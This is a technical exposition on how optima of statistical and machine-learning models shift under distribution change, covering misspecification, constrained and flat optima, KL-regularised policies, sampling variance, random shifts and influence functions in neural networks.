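A model's misfit can be small on average over the old data but large where the new data fall. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) call this misspecification amplification. They assume that the learner can choose a predictor within ε of the true function at every input, and that no input becomes more than C times as common after the shift. Even with infinite data, least squares can choose a predictor whose squared error on the new data is almost Cε², although the learner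 could have chosen one whose squared error is at most ε².

Their construction needs only two predictors. Take ε = 0.05 and C = 100. The good predictor is off by 0.05 everywhere, so its average squared error is 0.0025. The bad one is exact on 99% of the old data and off by just under 0.5 on the remaining 1%. Its average squared error is slightly below 0.0025, so least squares selects it. If the new inputs all fall in that 1%, the bad predictor's average squared error is nearly 0.25, about a hundred times that of the good one.

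Importance weighting would select the good predictor here, but it requires the engineer to know the new input distribution. Amortila and colleagues propose disagreement-based regression, which doesn't require that knowledge. It compares each candidate with every other, counting only the inputs where their predictions differ by at least a threshold, and picks the candidate whose worst result in these comparisons is best. With a threshold of 0.15, the comparison ignores the 99% of the data where the predictors differ by only 0.05 and uses the remaining 1%, where the bad predictor does clearly worse.

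With enough data, the method's squared error on the new distribution is at most a constant times ε², however large C is, as long as it is finite. This excludes the shift from [0, 1] to [0, 2], where C is infinite. The guarantee also requires at least one available model to be close to the truth at every input. If every model is badly wrong somewhere, whichever one the learner selects will have a large error when the new data concentrate where that model is wrong.

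## What changes when the optimum lies on a boundary, is tied or is flat?

The formula for the direction of movement requires an interior optimum and an invertible Hessian. If the optimum lies on a boundary, a shift in the data may not move it at all. If the risk has no curvature at the optimum, a tiny shift can move the optimum a long way. If two separate optima are tied, a tiny shift can make the best model jump from one to the other.

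### Constraints and multipliers

Suppose a learner estimates a mean with the loss ½(θ − z)², but θ may not exceed 1. If the data have mean m, the best allowed value is m when m is below 1, and 1 otherwise. If the mean starts at 1.3 and falls, the optimum stays at 1 until the mean drops below 1, then moves one for one with the mean.

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions extend the first-order condition to problems like this. Write each constraint as gᵢ(θ) ≤ 0 and give it a number yᵢ, its multiplier. Apart from some degenerate cases, an optimum satisfies

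∇R(θ) + Σ yᵢ∇gᵢ(θ) = 0, with yᵢ ≥ 0, gᵢ(θ) ≤ 0 and yᵢgᵢ(θ) = 0.

By the last equation, a multiplier can be positive only if its constraint is active, that is, only if the constraint holds with equality. In the example, g(θ) = θ − 1, so the first equation is θ − m + y = 0. For m = 1.3, the solution is θ = 1 and y = 0.3. The multiplier is the rate at which the lowest risk falls as the constraint loosens, so raising the cap from 1 to 1.01 lowers the risk by about 0.003.

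If the mean falls from 1.3 to 1.2, θ doesn't change but the multiplier falls from 0.3 to 0.2. In this problem the multiplier is also the distance the mean can fall before θ starts to move. When the mean is exactly 1, the constraint is active but its multiplier is zero. The optimum then moves with the mean if the mean falls but stays at 1 if it rises, so it has no derivative there. Its displacement never exceeds the change in the mean, which is consistent with the β/γ bound.

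Benko and Rockafellar sort constraints by how they respond to a small shift. An inactive constraint stays inactive, and one with a positive multiplier continues to hold with equality. An active constraint with a zero multiplier may stay active or become inactive. For smooth problems, they recall two standard conditions that together guarantee that the solution and its multipliers are locally unique and move at most in proportion to a small perturbation (a Lipschitz response).

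The strong second-order condition requires the Lagrangian, R + Σ yᵢgᵢ, to have positive curvature in every direction that leaves the constraints with positive multipliers, and any equality constraints, unchanged to first order. Active constraints with zero multipliers don't narrow this set of directions, because a small shift could make them inactive. The other condition is that the gradients of all the active constraints are linearly independent. If the perturbations are rich enough, these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient.

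Linearly dependent constraint gradients can make the multipliers non-unique without changing how the optimum moves. For example, if we write the cap twice, as θ ≤ 1 and 2θ ≤ 2, the KKT conditions require only that the multipliers satisfy y₁ + 2y₂ = 0.3, and θ moves exactly as before.

In other problems the solution itself moves faster than the perturbation. Suppose a learner minimises the larger of two groups' losses, 1 + θ² and 1 + u − θ². At u = 0 the best θ is 0. For small positive u, the larger loss is smallest where the two losses are equal, at θ = ±√(u/2), so raising u from 0 to 0.0002 moves the best θ by 0.01, fifty times the change in u. This problem is equivalent to minimising t subject to both losses being at most t. At u = 0 both constraints are active at the solution and have the same gradient there.

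*Lipschitz and Hölder stability of optimization problems and generalized equations* (2016) covers cases like this. It requires a weaker condition than independent gradients, and that condition holds here because raising t satisfies both constraints strictly. If the objective also grows at least quadratically away from the optimum, the optimum moves by at most a constant times a root of the perturbation.

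### A proof that uses the interior assumption

Wendels and Kutz (2026), in *Data-driven discovery of sparse governing equations with parameterized operators*, prove a stability result that depends on the optimum being interior. They infer a differential equation from measurements by fitting the coefficients of a list of candidate terms and a parameter α, such as the order of a fractional derivative, which must stay in an allowed range. Their objective is the squared error plus a penalty of λ² for each non-zero coefficient.

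With the set of non-zero coefficients held fixed, the gradient of the squared error is zero at a strict local minimiser with α strictly inside its range. If the Hessian is also positive definite there, the implicit function theorem gives a nearby point where the gradient of the perturbed error is zero. Integrating the derivative of this solution along the path from the old data to the new data shows that the displacement is at most a constant times the size of the perturbation. For small perturbations, the non-zero coefficients stay non-zero, and adding another term would increase the objective.

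If α is at an end of its range, the gradient there might not be zero, in which case the implicit function theorem can't be applied to the equation that sets the gradient to zero. With positive curvature and a fixed set of terms, the displacement could still be stable, but the optimum might not be differentiable, as in the capped mean at m = 1.

Wendels and Kutz note that their theorem doesn't show that an algorithm will find the nearby minimiser. In one test, they smoothed noisy data from a heat equation and compared two algorithms on 20 datasets at each of five noise levels. One recovered the correct terms every time. The other estimates α before it drops any terms, and it returned the wrong equation every time because a different term could reproduce the data almost as well at another value of α.

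### Linear losses

Now let the loss be −zθ, with θ between −1 and 1. If the data have mean m, the risk is −mθ, so the optimum is 1 when m is positive and −1 when m is negative. When m isn't zero, a small enough shift doesn't move the optimum. The strong second-order condition holds in this case even though the risk is linear, because no nonzero direction leaves the active constraint unchanged. The constraint's multiplier is |m|. At m = 0 the multiplier is zero and every allowed θ is optimal.

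When the mean falls from 0.01 to −0.01, the optimum therefore moves from 1 to −1, a hundred times as far. Halving the shift doubles this ratio, so no constant bounds it.

Kinks in a loss can cause the same kind of jump without an explicit constraint. Suppose 49% of the data points are 1 and the rest are 0. The estimate with the lowest mean absolute error is the median, which is 0. If the share of ones rises to 51%, the median becomes 1. The optimum has moved by 1, which is fifty times the W1 distance of 0.02 between the two distributions.

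Planning problems often have linear costs, such as when a company chooses how much to ship along each route based on forecast prices. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (Tan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the best plan stays at one corner of the feasible set as the forecast changes, then jumps to another. This makes it hard to train a forecaster on the quality of the resulting plans, because the gradient is zero wherever the plan doesn't change.

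Adding a quadratic penalty (γ/2)‖θ‖² to the cost makes the optimum the allowed point closest to −c/γ, where c is the vector of forecast costs. Projecting two points onto a convex set never increases the distance between them, so the optimum moves at most 1/γ times as far as c does. In the one-parameter example, the optimum becomes m/γ, cut off at −1 and 1. With γ = 0.1, shifting m from 0.01 to −0.01 moves the optimum from 0.1 to −0.1, a distance of 0.2, compared with 2 without the penalty.

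The penalty makes the chosen point slightly worse on the original loss. In this example the shortfall is at most γ/4, or 0.025, which occurs at m = 0.05. Tan and colleagues show that, besides smoothing, the penalty with a suitable γ gives the plan with the lowest worst-case cost when the forecast may be off by up to a fixed distance. But if γ is above a certain threshold, a forecaster trained on the convex loss they propose may remain suboptimal however much data it has.

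### Two minima of equal depth

A risk's global minimum can jump even if the risk has positive curvature at every local minimum. For example, when m is near 0, the risk (θ² − 1)² − mθ has one minimum near −1 and another near 1. At m = 0 they are equally deep. If m goes from −0.01 to 0.01, each minimum moves by only about 0.0025, but the global minimum switches from the left one to the right one, a move of about 2.

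The lowest value of the risk is about −0.01 both before and after the shift. In general, if two risks differ by at most η at every allowed parameter, their lowest values also differ by at most η, however far apart their minimisers are.

A small example from Wendels and Kutz has three competing solutions. Their equation holds exactly for every α, so only the penalty on non-zero coefficients favours particular values. When λ is below about 0.707, the global minimisers have a single term, with α = 0 or α = 1. Above that, the global minimiser has no terms and α = 1/2. Changing λ changes the ranking of the local minimisers but doesn't move them. The lowest value of the objective goes from 0.49 at λ = 0.70 to 0.50 at λ = 0.71.

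### Flat minima

The optimum can also move disproportionately far without jumping. Suppose the risk is θ⁴/4 − hθ, where h is the mean of the data. Its derivative is θ³ − h, so the optimum is the cube root of h. Raising h from 0 to 0.001 moves the optimum by 0.1, a hundred times the shift. Raising h from 0 to 0.000001 instead moves the optimum by 0.01, ten thousand times the shift. The second derivative at θ = 0 is zero, so the β/γ bound doesn't apply at h = 0.

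How fast the risk grows near its minimum determines how far a small tilt can move it. Suppose that at distance d from the minimum the risk is higher by at least c·dᵏ, for some k greater than 1. Subtracting hθ lowers the risk at that distance by at most hd relative to the old optimum. A point can be the new optimum only if this makes up for the growth, so c·dᵏ ≤ hd, and

d ≤ (h/c)^(1/(k−1)).

For k = 2, the displacement is at most proportional to the tilt. In the example, k = 4 and c = 1/4, so the displacement is at most about 0.16 when h = 0.001.

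*On the growth of nonconvex functionals at strict local minimizers* (2024) proves a converse, that the minimum's movement can be bounded by a constant times some power of the tilt only if the risk grows at least as fast as some power of the distance from the minimum. The function e^(−1/θ²), set to zero at θ = 0, grows more slowly than any power near its minimum, so it has no such bound. A tilt of 0.001 moves this minimum by about 0.30, and a tilt of 0.000001 moves it by about 0.23.

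Even if the optimum moves far along a flat minimum, keeping the old one adds little loss. In the θ⁴/4 example with h = 0.001, it adds only 0.000075 to the risk. The loss of a large neural network can be flat in whole directions, so that many parameter settings share the lowest loss and there is no single optimum.

### Policies with a KL penalty

A language model's policy, π, assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. When developers train the model with a reward model, they maximise the expected reward Σπ(y)r(y), where r(y) is the reward model's score for answer y. This sum is linear in the probabilities, which must be non-negative and sum to 1, so the best policy is usually at a corner, where one answer has probability 1. A reward that omits some attribute of the answers can therefore push that attribute to its limit.

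*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that the best attainable value changes at most in proportion to the change in the rewards, but the best policy can jump when several actions are tied. Even the smallest increase in the value of one tied action makes it the only optimum. A policy that chooses evenly among ten tied actions still jumps, because 90% of the probability moves to the action whose value increased. But a small enough change in the rewards cannot make a clearly worse action optimal.

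Xu points out that ties are likely when a reward checks only the final answer, because sound and unsound reasoning can reach the same answer and get the same score. A small bonus for formatting or a small penalty for length can then decide which kind of response is optimal. Xu suggests that such jumps explain several abrupt changes seen in trained language models. However, the proof concerns exact optima without a penalty, and training may stop far from an exact optimum, so these changes could have other causes.

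Developers commonly add a KL penalty, which subtracts τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from a reference policy π₀. The objective becomes

Σπ(y)r(y) − τ Σπ(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a multiplier c for the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives

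r(y) − τ(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + c = 0,

and therefore π(y) is proportional to π₀(y)exp(r(y)/τ).

This optimum is never at a corner if the reference policy gives several answers positive probability. As the probability of one of these answers approaches zero, the marginal benefit of raising it grows without limit, so the optimum gives each of them some probability. The only constraint that still matters is that the probabilities sum to 1.

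*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the penalty also makes the optimum unique, and that any other policy falls short of it by exactly τ times that policy's KL divergence from the optimum. The penalty strength τ therefore has the same role as the curvature γ.

To find how the policy responds to a change in the reward, replace r with r + εδ, where δ(y) is the change for answer y. The logarithm of each probability then changes at the rate (δ(y) − E[δ])/τ, where the mean is over answers from the current policy. Subtracting E[δ] keeps the sum of the probabilities at 1. For any quantity f that depends on the answer, such as its length, this gives

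dE[f]/dε = Cov(f, δ)/τ.

For example, if the reward rises for answers that tend to be long, the average length rises, even if the new reward doesn't measure length. The formula is a case of the earlier one with the inverse Hessian, because the covariances divided by τ are the inverse of the penalty's Hessian, restricted to changes that keep the sum of the probabilities at 1.

Suppose there are two answers with rewards 1 and 0.99, equally likely under the reference policy, and τ = 0.1. The first answer has probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.1)) ≈ 0.525. If the second reward rises by 0.02, the first answer's probability falls to 0.475, a fall of about 0.05, as the covariance formula predicts. The next table gives the first answer's probability for other penalties.

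| Penalty strength τ | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
| 0.01 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0.5025 | 0.4975 |

A penalty of τ = 0.001 technically removes the jump, but the policy still changes almost completely because the difference in reward is ten times τ. The best value of the objective is much less sensitive to τ. It changes at the rate E[δ] and rises by 0.01 in every row of this example. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the first three derivatives of this value for policies that act over several steps.

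The covariance formula is accurate only when the reward changes are small compared with τ. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves an exact formula for the move from the reference policy to the optimum. The same algebra applies to the move from an old optimum to a new one, where the mean of f changes by

Cov(f, e^(δ/τ)) / E[e^(δ/τ)].

Suppose an answer has probability 0.001 under the old policy and its reward rises by 1, again with τ = 0.1. The first-order formula predicts that its probability will rise to about 0.011. The exact new probability is about 0.957, because e¹⁰ is about 22,000. An error in the reward model on a very rare answer can therefore give that answer most of the probability under the new policy.

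Xu proves a bound for an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, and the bound holds for reward changes of any size. When the policy makes a single choice, the total probability that moves between answers is at most the largest change in any reward divided by 2τ. In the two-answer example, the bound is 0.1 and the actual movement is 0.05. For a policy that acts over many steps, the bound is also divided by 1 minus the discount factor (the weight on each step's reward relative to the step before), so a discount factor of 0.99 makes it a hundred times larger.

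The single-choice bound also holds for other reference policies, so it can be combined with a bound on how far the reward model's parameters move when its training data shift. If the reward is linear in features of the answer, and no feature vector is longer than B, moving the parameters by a distance d changes each reward by at most Bd. The total probability that shifts between answers is then at most Bd/(2τ).

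## Does the optimum found from a finite sample behave like the population optimum?

A sample is a slightly shifted version of the distribution it came from. If Pₙ is the distribution that puts weight 1/n on each of n examples, the empirical optimum is θ(Pₙ), the optimum map applied to Pₙ. When the population optimum θ(P) is interior and the loss has positive curvature there, the typical distance between θ(Pₙ) and θ(P) shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

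### The sandwich formula

Let p = θ(P) be the population optimum, p̂ the empirical optimum and Rₙ the empirical risk. The gradient of Rₙ is zero at p̂. Expanding it around p gives

0 = ∇Rₙ(p̂) ≈ ∇Rₙ(p) + H(p̂ − p),

and therefore

p̂ − p ≈ −H⁻¹∇Rₙ(p).

The gradient on the right is an average over n independent examples. Each example's gradient has mean zero, because p satisfies the first-order condition for P. If Σ is the covariance matrix of one example's gradient at p, the average has covariance Σ/n, so

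Cov(p̂) ≈ H⁻¹ΣH⁻¹/n.

Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance because the two copies of H⁻¹ enclose Σ. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) credits it to Huber's 1967 work. The sandwich covariance is also the influence function's covariance divided by n, because p̂ − p is approximately the average influence of the sampled points.

In the running example with inputs on [0, 1], the gradient at the best slope is 0.75x² − x³. Its variance is

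0.5625/5 − 1.5/6 + 1/7 ≈ 0.00536.

With H = 1/3, the variance of the fitted slope is about 9 × 0.00536/n = 0.048/n, so its standard error is about 0.22/√n.

The targets in this example have no noise, so the slope varies only because the line doesn't fit the curve and each sample has a different mix of inputs. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives separate variance formulas for correct and misspecified models. The usual variance formula for a correct linear model divides the average squared residual by nE[x²]. Here it gives a standard error of 0.19/√n, which is about 12% too small.

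With 100 examples, the standard error of the fitted slope is 0.022. Stretching the range of inputs by a tenth moves the optimum by 0.075, more than three times the standard error. With 10,000 examples, the standard error falls to 0.0022, but the displacement is still 0.075. Multiplying every sampled input by 1.1 multiplies the fitted slope by 1.1, whatever the sample size.

### Boundaries and flat minima

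*Calibrated inference* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2022) lists conditions for the formula. The population gradient must be zero at p, the Hessian at p must be invertible, and p̂ must converge to p as the sample grows.

The first condition can fail at a boundary. If we estimate a mean, capped at 1, from 100 examples with standard deviation 1, the formula gives a standard error of 0.1. But if the true mean is 1.3, the estimate is exactly 1 in about 99.9% of samples. Even if the true mean is 1, so that the gradient at 1 is zero, half of the samples give exactly 1 and the rest give less, so the estimate averages about 0.96 and isn't normally distributed.

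At a flat minimum, H is singular and the sample optimum converges more slowly to the population optimum. For example, the risk θ⁴/4 − hθ has its optimum at the cube root of the mean h. When the true mean is 0, the error in the sample optimum shrinks as n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much data.

### Why W1 asks for too many examples

The β/γ bound also applies to the shift from P to Pₙ, but W1(P, Pₙ) shrinks slowly when the data have many dimensions. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, derive a rate of n^(−1/d) for d-dimensional data. In ten dimensions, halving the distance therefore takes about a thousand times as many examples. Perdomo and colleagues apply this argument to repeated retraining, and the number of examples they require per round grows exponentially with the dimension.

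This is far too pessimistic for estimating a mean. If the data are uniform on the unit cube in ten dimensions, getting W1 down to 0.1 takes more than a billion examples, because a typical point in the cube must have an example nearby. But the total variance of the data is 10/12, so the sample mean has a root-mean-square error of √(0.83/n), and 84 examples are enough to get this below 0.1. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) makes the same comparison in general, showing that the rate of convergence depends on the dimension for Wasserstein distances but not for sample means.

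W1 compares the averages of a large class of functions, but the optimum depends on far fewer averages. If the empirical risk has curvature at least γ, the gradient bound limits the distance between p̂ and p to ‖∇Rₙ(p)‖/γ, which involves only the average gradient at p. The expected squared distance is at most tr(Σ)/(γ²n), where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of the gradient's components. This sum may grow with the number of parameters, but quadrupling the data halves the error in any dimension.

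Another remedy is to use a weaker distance that compares averages of smoother functions only. *Convergence of Empirical Measures for i.i.d. samples in W^(−α, p)* (2025) proves a 1/√n rate for such distances, with a constant that depends on the dimension.

### Replacing one example

Algorithmic stability measures how much a fitted model's loss changes when one training example is replaced. In the uniform version, which Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced in 2002, a learning method is ε-stable if no such replacement changes the loss on any possible example by more than ε.

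This follows from a bound on how far the optimum moves. Replacing one of n examples with another at distance t moves a probability mass of 1/n by that distance, so W1 is at most t/n and the optimum moves by at most (β/γ)t/n. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of θ, then ε is at most Lβt/(γn), where t is the largest possible distance between two examples. In the running example, the influence function ranges from −0.1875 to 0.75 on [0, 1], so replacing one example changes the slope by at most about 0.94/n to first order.

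Redrawing the whole sample from the same distribution replaces n examples, and each replacement moves the optimum by an amount of order 1/n. These movements are independent and partly cancel, so their sum is of order 1/√n. When a shift stretches the range, the movements are in the same direction on average, so their sum doesn't shrink as n grows. A learning method can therefore have excellent algorithmic stability even though its optimum moves far under a shift.

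Algorithmic stability limits overfitting. Swapping a training example with a new one from the same distribution leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged, so the expected gap between the loss on new examples and the training loss equals the expected change in loss from the swap. Stability bounds this change by ε. *On the Concentration of the Minimizers of Empirical Risks* (Escande, 2023) recounts how researchers turned this into bounds that hold with high probability. The early bounds were informative only if ε shrank at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, and later ones allow 1/√n.

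### Samples without a unique optimum

Most of these results bound the excess risk. Escande instead bounds the distance from each empirical minimiser to the nearest population minimiser, which is well defined even if there are several population minimisers. Near its minimisers, the risk must grow at least as fast as a constant times some power of the distance from them, but it doesn't have to be convex. When it grows quadratically and the loss is smooth enough, the distance shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, whatever the dimension. The rate is slower for flatter minima. Escande is unsure how much of this slowing comes from the method of proof, but the cube-root example shows that some of it is unavoidable.

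One application is finding the direction in which data vary most. A unit vector and its negative describe the same direction, so they have equal risk in every sample as well as in the population. Escande's theorem can cover this kind of tie because it also requires the empirical risk to grow away from its own minimisers.

That requirement fails if the sample breaks the tie. For the risk (θ² − 1)² − mθ, the sign of the mean m determines which of the two minima is lower. If the data distribution is symmetric around 0, two independent samples have optima about 2 apart half the time. More data doesn't change this, although each optimum gets closer to −1 or 1.

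*On the stability of solutions to random optimization problems under small perturbations* (Chatterjee and Ray, 2024) studies a weaker property that allows such jumps. Consider the shortest closed tour through n random points in a square. For each point, move it to a new random location, leave the others in place, and find the new shortest tour. Chatterjee and Ray prove that, with high probability, nearly all of these n tours are close to one of a limited number of tours, and this limit doesn't grow with n. The distance between two tours is the number of edges that belong to only one of them, divided by n.

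They prove the same property for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model of a disordered magnet, in which every pair of spins has a random coupling. Chatterjee had earlier proved that this model is chaotic under small perturbations, but those perturbations slightly change all the couplings. The model has many very different configurations whose energies are within a tiny fraction of the minimum, so such changes can make a distant one optimal. The new result concerns replacing a small part of the couplings. This changes the energies much less, and only a limited number of substantially different configurations have energies close enough to the minimum to become optimal.

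Some problems have no near-optimal solutions far from the optimum. For the random assignment problem, which pairs two sets of items at the lowest total cost, Aldous proved that any solution far from the optimum costs more by at least a fixed fraction. If each cost changes by a small enough fraction, the optimum therefore can't move far.

### Many small random shifts

Real datasets often differ from the target distribution in many small, unplanned ways. *Nonparametric Regression for Random Unbiased Perturbations* (2025) gives the example of delays recorded on a single day. The weather that day affects every record, so recording more delays on the same day doesn't average out its effect.

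The random-shift model of Jeong and Rothenhäusler describes such differences. It divides the data space into m regions of equal probability under the target distribution, then multiplies each region's probability by an independent random weight with mean 1. The resulting probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1, define the distribution the training data come from. Since the regions cover inputs and targets jointly, the relation between input and target changes too.

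In *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026) show that the average of any function f over n training examples then has variance of approximately

(1/n + δ²)Var(f), with δ² = Var(W)/m,

where W is the weight of a region. The first term comes from sampling and the second from the shift. Applying this to the gradient at the target optimum gives

Cov(p̂) ≈ (1/n + δ²)H⁻¹ΣH⁻¹.

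The sandwich covariance therefore determines the sensitivity to both kinds of error, but only the sampling error shrinks as n grows. If there are 100 regions and their weights have variance 1, then δ = 0.1. The next table gives the typical error of the slope in the running example.

| Examples | Sampling error only | With random shift, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0220 | 0.0311 |
| 1,000 | 0.0069 | 0.0230 |
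| 10,000 | 0.0022 | 0.0221 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0220 |

In *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024) analyse the case where the shift dominates and prove that the excess risk is then proportional to 1/m instead of 1/n. Even a million examples are no better here than 100 examples from the target distribution.

A random shift can move the optimum even when the model is well specified. If the target is 2x plus noise, the shift also changes how often each value of the noise occurs, which moves the best slope. *Learning Under Random Distributional Shifts* (Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler, 2024) compares ways of using proxy and long-term outcomes and finds that error remains even with infinite data. Each part of this error is the strength of a shift times the predictor's sensitivity to that shift. For direct prediction,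 this sensitivity is the noise in the outcome.

The usual standard error leaves out the δ² term, because the spread of examples within one dataset doesn't show how far the whole dataset has shifted. *Calibrated inference* estimates the missing part by comparing several estimators that would agree if there were no sampling error or shift, such as regressions with different valid sets of control variables. If the estimators would disagree even then, the confidence intervals tend to be too wide.

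Adding data from other sources can reduce the error even when collecting more from the same source would not. If the shifts at K sources are independent and equally strong, weighting the sources equally divides δ² by K. In the running example, 1,000 examples from each of ten sources give an error of about 0.007, compared with 0.022 for 10,000 examples from one source. But a source that differs much more from the target can make the fit worse. Jeong and Rothenhäusler trained models on Californian data to predict incomes in Washington state, and adding data from Puerto Rico with equal weight increased the error. When they instead chose the weights by comparing how common each occupation was in the three places, the Puerto Rican data got almost no weight.

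Some evidence suggests that real shifts follow this pattern. Zhang and Rothenhäusler compared sales records from different stores and found that the standardised differences in averages were roughly normal but more spread out than sampling alone would produce. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) analysed 680 replication studies from laboratories at 65 sites that had tried to follow the same protocols. Prediction intervals calculated as if all sites had the same distribution contained the results from other sites too rarely, and adjusting for participants' recorded characteristics didn't fix this.

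Jin and colleagues warn that the model may not suit deliberate changes, such as recruiting middle-aged participants instead of students. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) allows for both kinds of change by multiplying a fixed density ratio by a random one. Averaging over many sources reduces only the random part.

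## What can be said about neural networks, which have no single optimum?

A neural network usually has many settings of its weights that fit the training data equally well, so there is no single distance between the old optimum and the new one. Two related quantities are still well defined. One is how the trained model would move if it also had to stay close to its current weights and outputs. The other is how an average over many near-optimal models changes when the data shift. In experiments, the second quantity has often predicted the direction of the change that retraining causes, but not reliably its size.

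### Why the classical formula fails

The line in the running example becomes a tiny network if its slope is written as the product of two weights, a and b, so that the output is abx. The network can represent the same lines as before. For inputs on [0, 1], its risk is (ab − 0.75)²/6 plus a constant, so every pair with ab = 0.75 is optimal. These pairs form a curve along which the risk is constant, so the Hessian is singular there, and the equation behind the influence function has infinitely many solutions.

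If the range of inputs widens to [0, 1.1], the optimal pairs are those with ab = 0.825. Training that resumes from a = b = 0.866 ends at a = b = 0.908, which is 0.06 from where it resumed. A fresh run that starts from negative weights can end at a = b = −0.908, which is 2.51 from that same point. Both runs give the same line, and its slope has risen by 0.075, as it did with one weight. In larger networks, two minimisers can also make different predictions on inputs outside the training data.

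Engineers also often stop training before it reaches an optimum. Suppose training on 100 examples spread evenly over [0, 1] stops at a slope of 0.70, when the optimum is 0.75. Deleting an example at x = 1 lowers the optimum to about 0.742, but retraining to convergence still raises the slope from 0.70 to about 0.742, because the extra training has a larger effect than the deletion.

Bae and colleagues measured how much five factors contribute to the mismatch between influence scores and actual retraining: the choice of starting weights, early stopping, damping, the linear approximation, and solving the linear system only roughly. Damping adds a multiple of the identity to the Hessian to make it invertible. For logistic regression with a quadratic penalty, all five contributions were small. For neural networks, starting weights, early stopping and damping caused most of the mismatch, while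 the two approximation errors were usually at least ten times smaller.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Since the approximation errors are small, influence scores must be accurate estimates of something other than retraining. Bae and colleagues call it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let θ₀ be the trained weights, and suppose we want to remove an example z from n training examples. The PBRF is the θ that minimises

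(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(θ, θ₀) − εℓ(z; θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², with ε = 1/n.

The first term penalises changes in the model's outputs on the training data. Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which is the loss at the new output minus its tangent-line estimate from the old output. When the loss is half the squared error, Dᵢ is half the squared difference between the two outputs. The second term rewards a higher loss on z, which cancels that example's effect on the model. The last term keeps the weights near θ₀, and λ sets the strength of this damping.

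When ε is zero, θ₀ minimises this objective even if training stopped early, because the model's own outputs have replaced the original targets. In the example with the slope of 0.70 and no damping, the PBRF gives a slope of about 0.691. The decrease of 0.009 is the effect of deleting the point, separate from the effect of training for longer.

An influence score therefore estimates how the model would change if it fitted one example less well while its other outputs and its weights stayed close to their current values, rather than what a fresh training run without that example would produce.

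Bae and colleagues tested this on image classifiers trained on a tenth of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They deleted 20 random examples, one at a time, and compared the predicted changes in test loss with those from retraining and from the PBRF. The table gives the correlations.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
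| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions per network, a few influential examples can dominate a correlation. For LeNet, the correlation with the PBRF falls from 0.93 to 0.52 when computed from ranks instead of values.

The PBRF is enough for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples, but it is less useful for predicting the result of a large shift in the data. When Bae and colleagues removed more of the training set, the error of the linear approximation rose sharply, and retraining from the trained weights diverged further from retraining from scratch. More damping reduced the linearisation error but moved the PBRF further from ordinary retraining.

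### Averaging over near-optimal weights

The statistical approach replaces the single optimum with a probability distribution over weights. Its density at θ is proportional to

exp(−sR(θ) − (κ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²).

Weights with a low risk get a high density. A larger s concentrates the distribution on the weights with the lowest risk, and a larger κ keeps it closer to the trained weights. When the loss is a negative log-likelihood, the distribution is a form of Bayesian posterior with a Gaussian prior centred on θ₀.

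An observable φ(θ) is any number computed from the weights, such as the loss on a benchmark or the slope ab. Its average under this distribution, ⟨φ⟩, has a single value even if the risk has a curve of minimisers. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the susceptibility of φ as the derivative of ⟨φ⟩ with respect to a shift in the data, divided by s.

Suppose a share ε of the data now comes from Q instead of P. The risk at θ changes by εD(θ), where D(θ) = R_Q(θ) − R_P(θ). This multiplies the density at θ by exp(−sεD(θ)), up to rescaling, so the new average is

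⟨φ⟩_ε = ⟨φ exp(−sεD)⟩ / ⟨exp(−sεD)⟩.

At ε = 0, the numerator is ⟨φ⟩ and its derivative is −s⟨φD⟩. The denominator is 1 and its derivative is −s⟨D⟩. The quotient rule then gives

d⟨φ⟩/dε = −s(⟨φD⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨D⟩) = −s Cov(φ, D),

and the susceptibility is −Cov(φ, D). The shift moves probability away from weights that do worse than average on Q relative to P. If those weights also tend to have a high φ, the average of φ falls. The formula for a policy with a KL penalty has the same form, with weights in place of answers, the negative risk as the reward, and τ = 1/s.

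For the original one-weight line with κ = 0, θ is normally distributed with mean 0.75 and variance 3/s. If Q puts all its mass at x, the covariance of θ with D is (3/s)(0.75x² − x³). Multiplying by −s gives 3x²(x − 0.75), which is exactly the influence function. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) notes that the scaled covariance and the influence function agree in the large-data limit when the usual assumptions about the optimum and the Hessian hold.

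The covariance doesn't require inverting the Hessian, so it still exists when the Hessian is singular. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) shows that such covariance formulas hold for both regular and singular models. For observables that depend only on the model's predictions, such as ab, the formulas describe how the predictions respond rather than how a particular choice of weights does.

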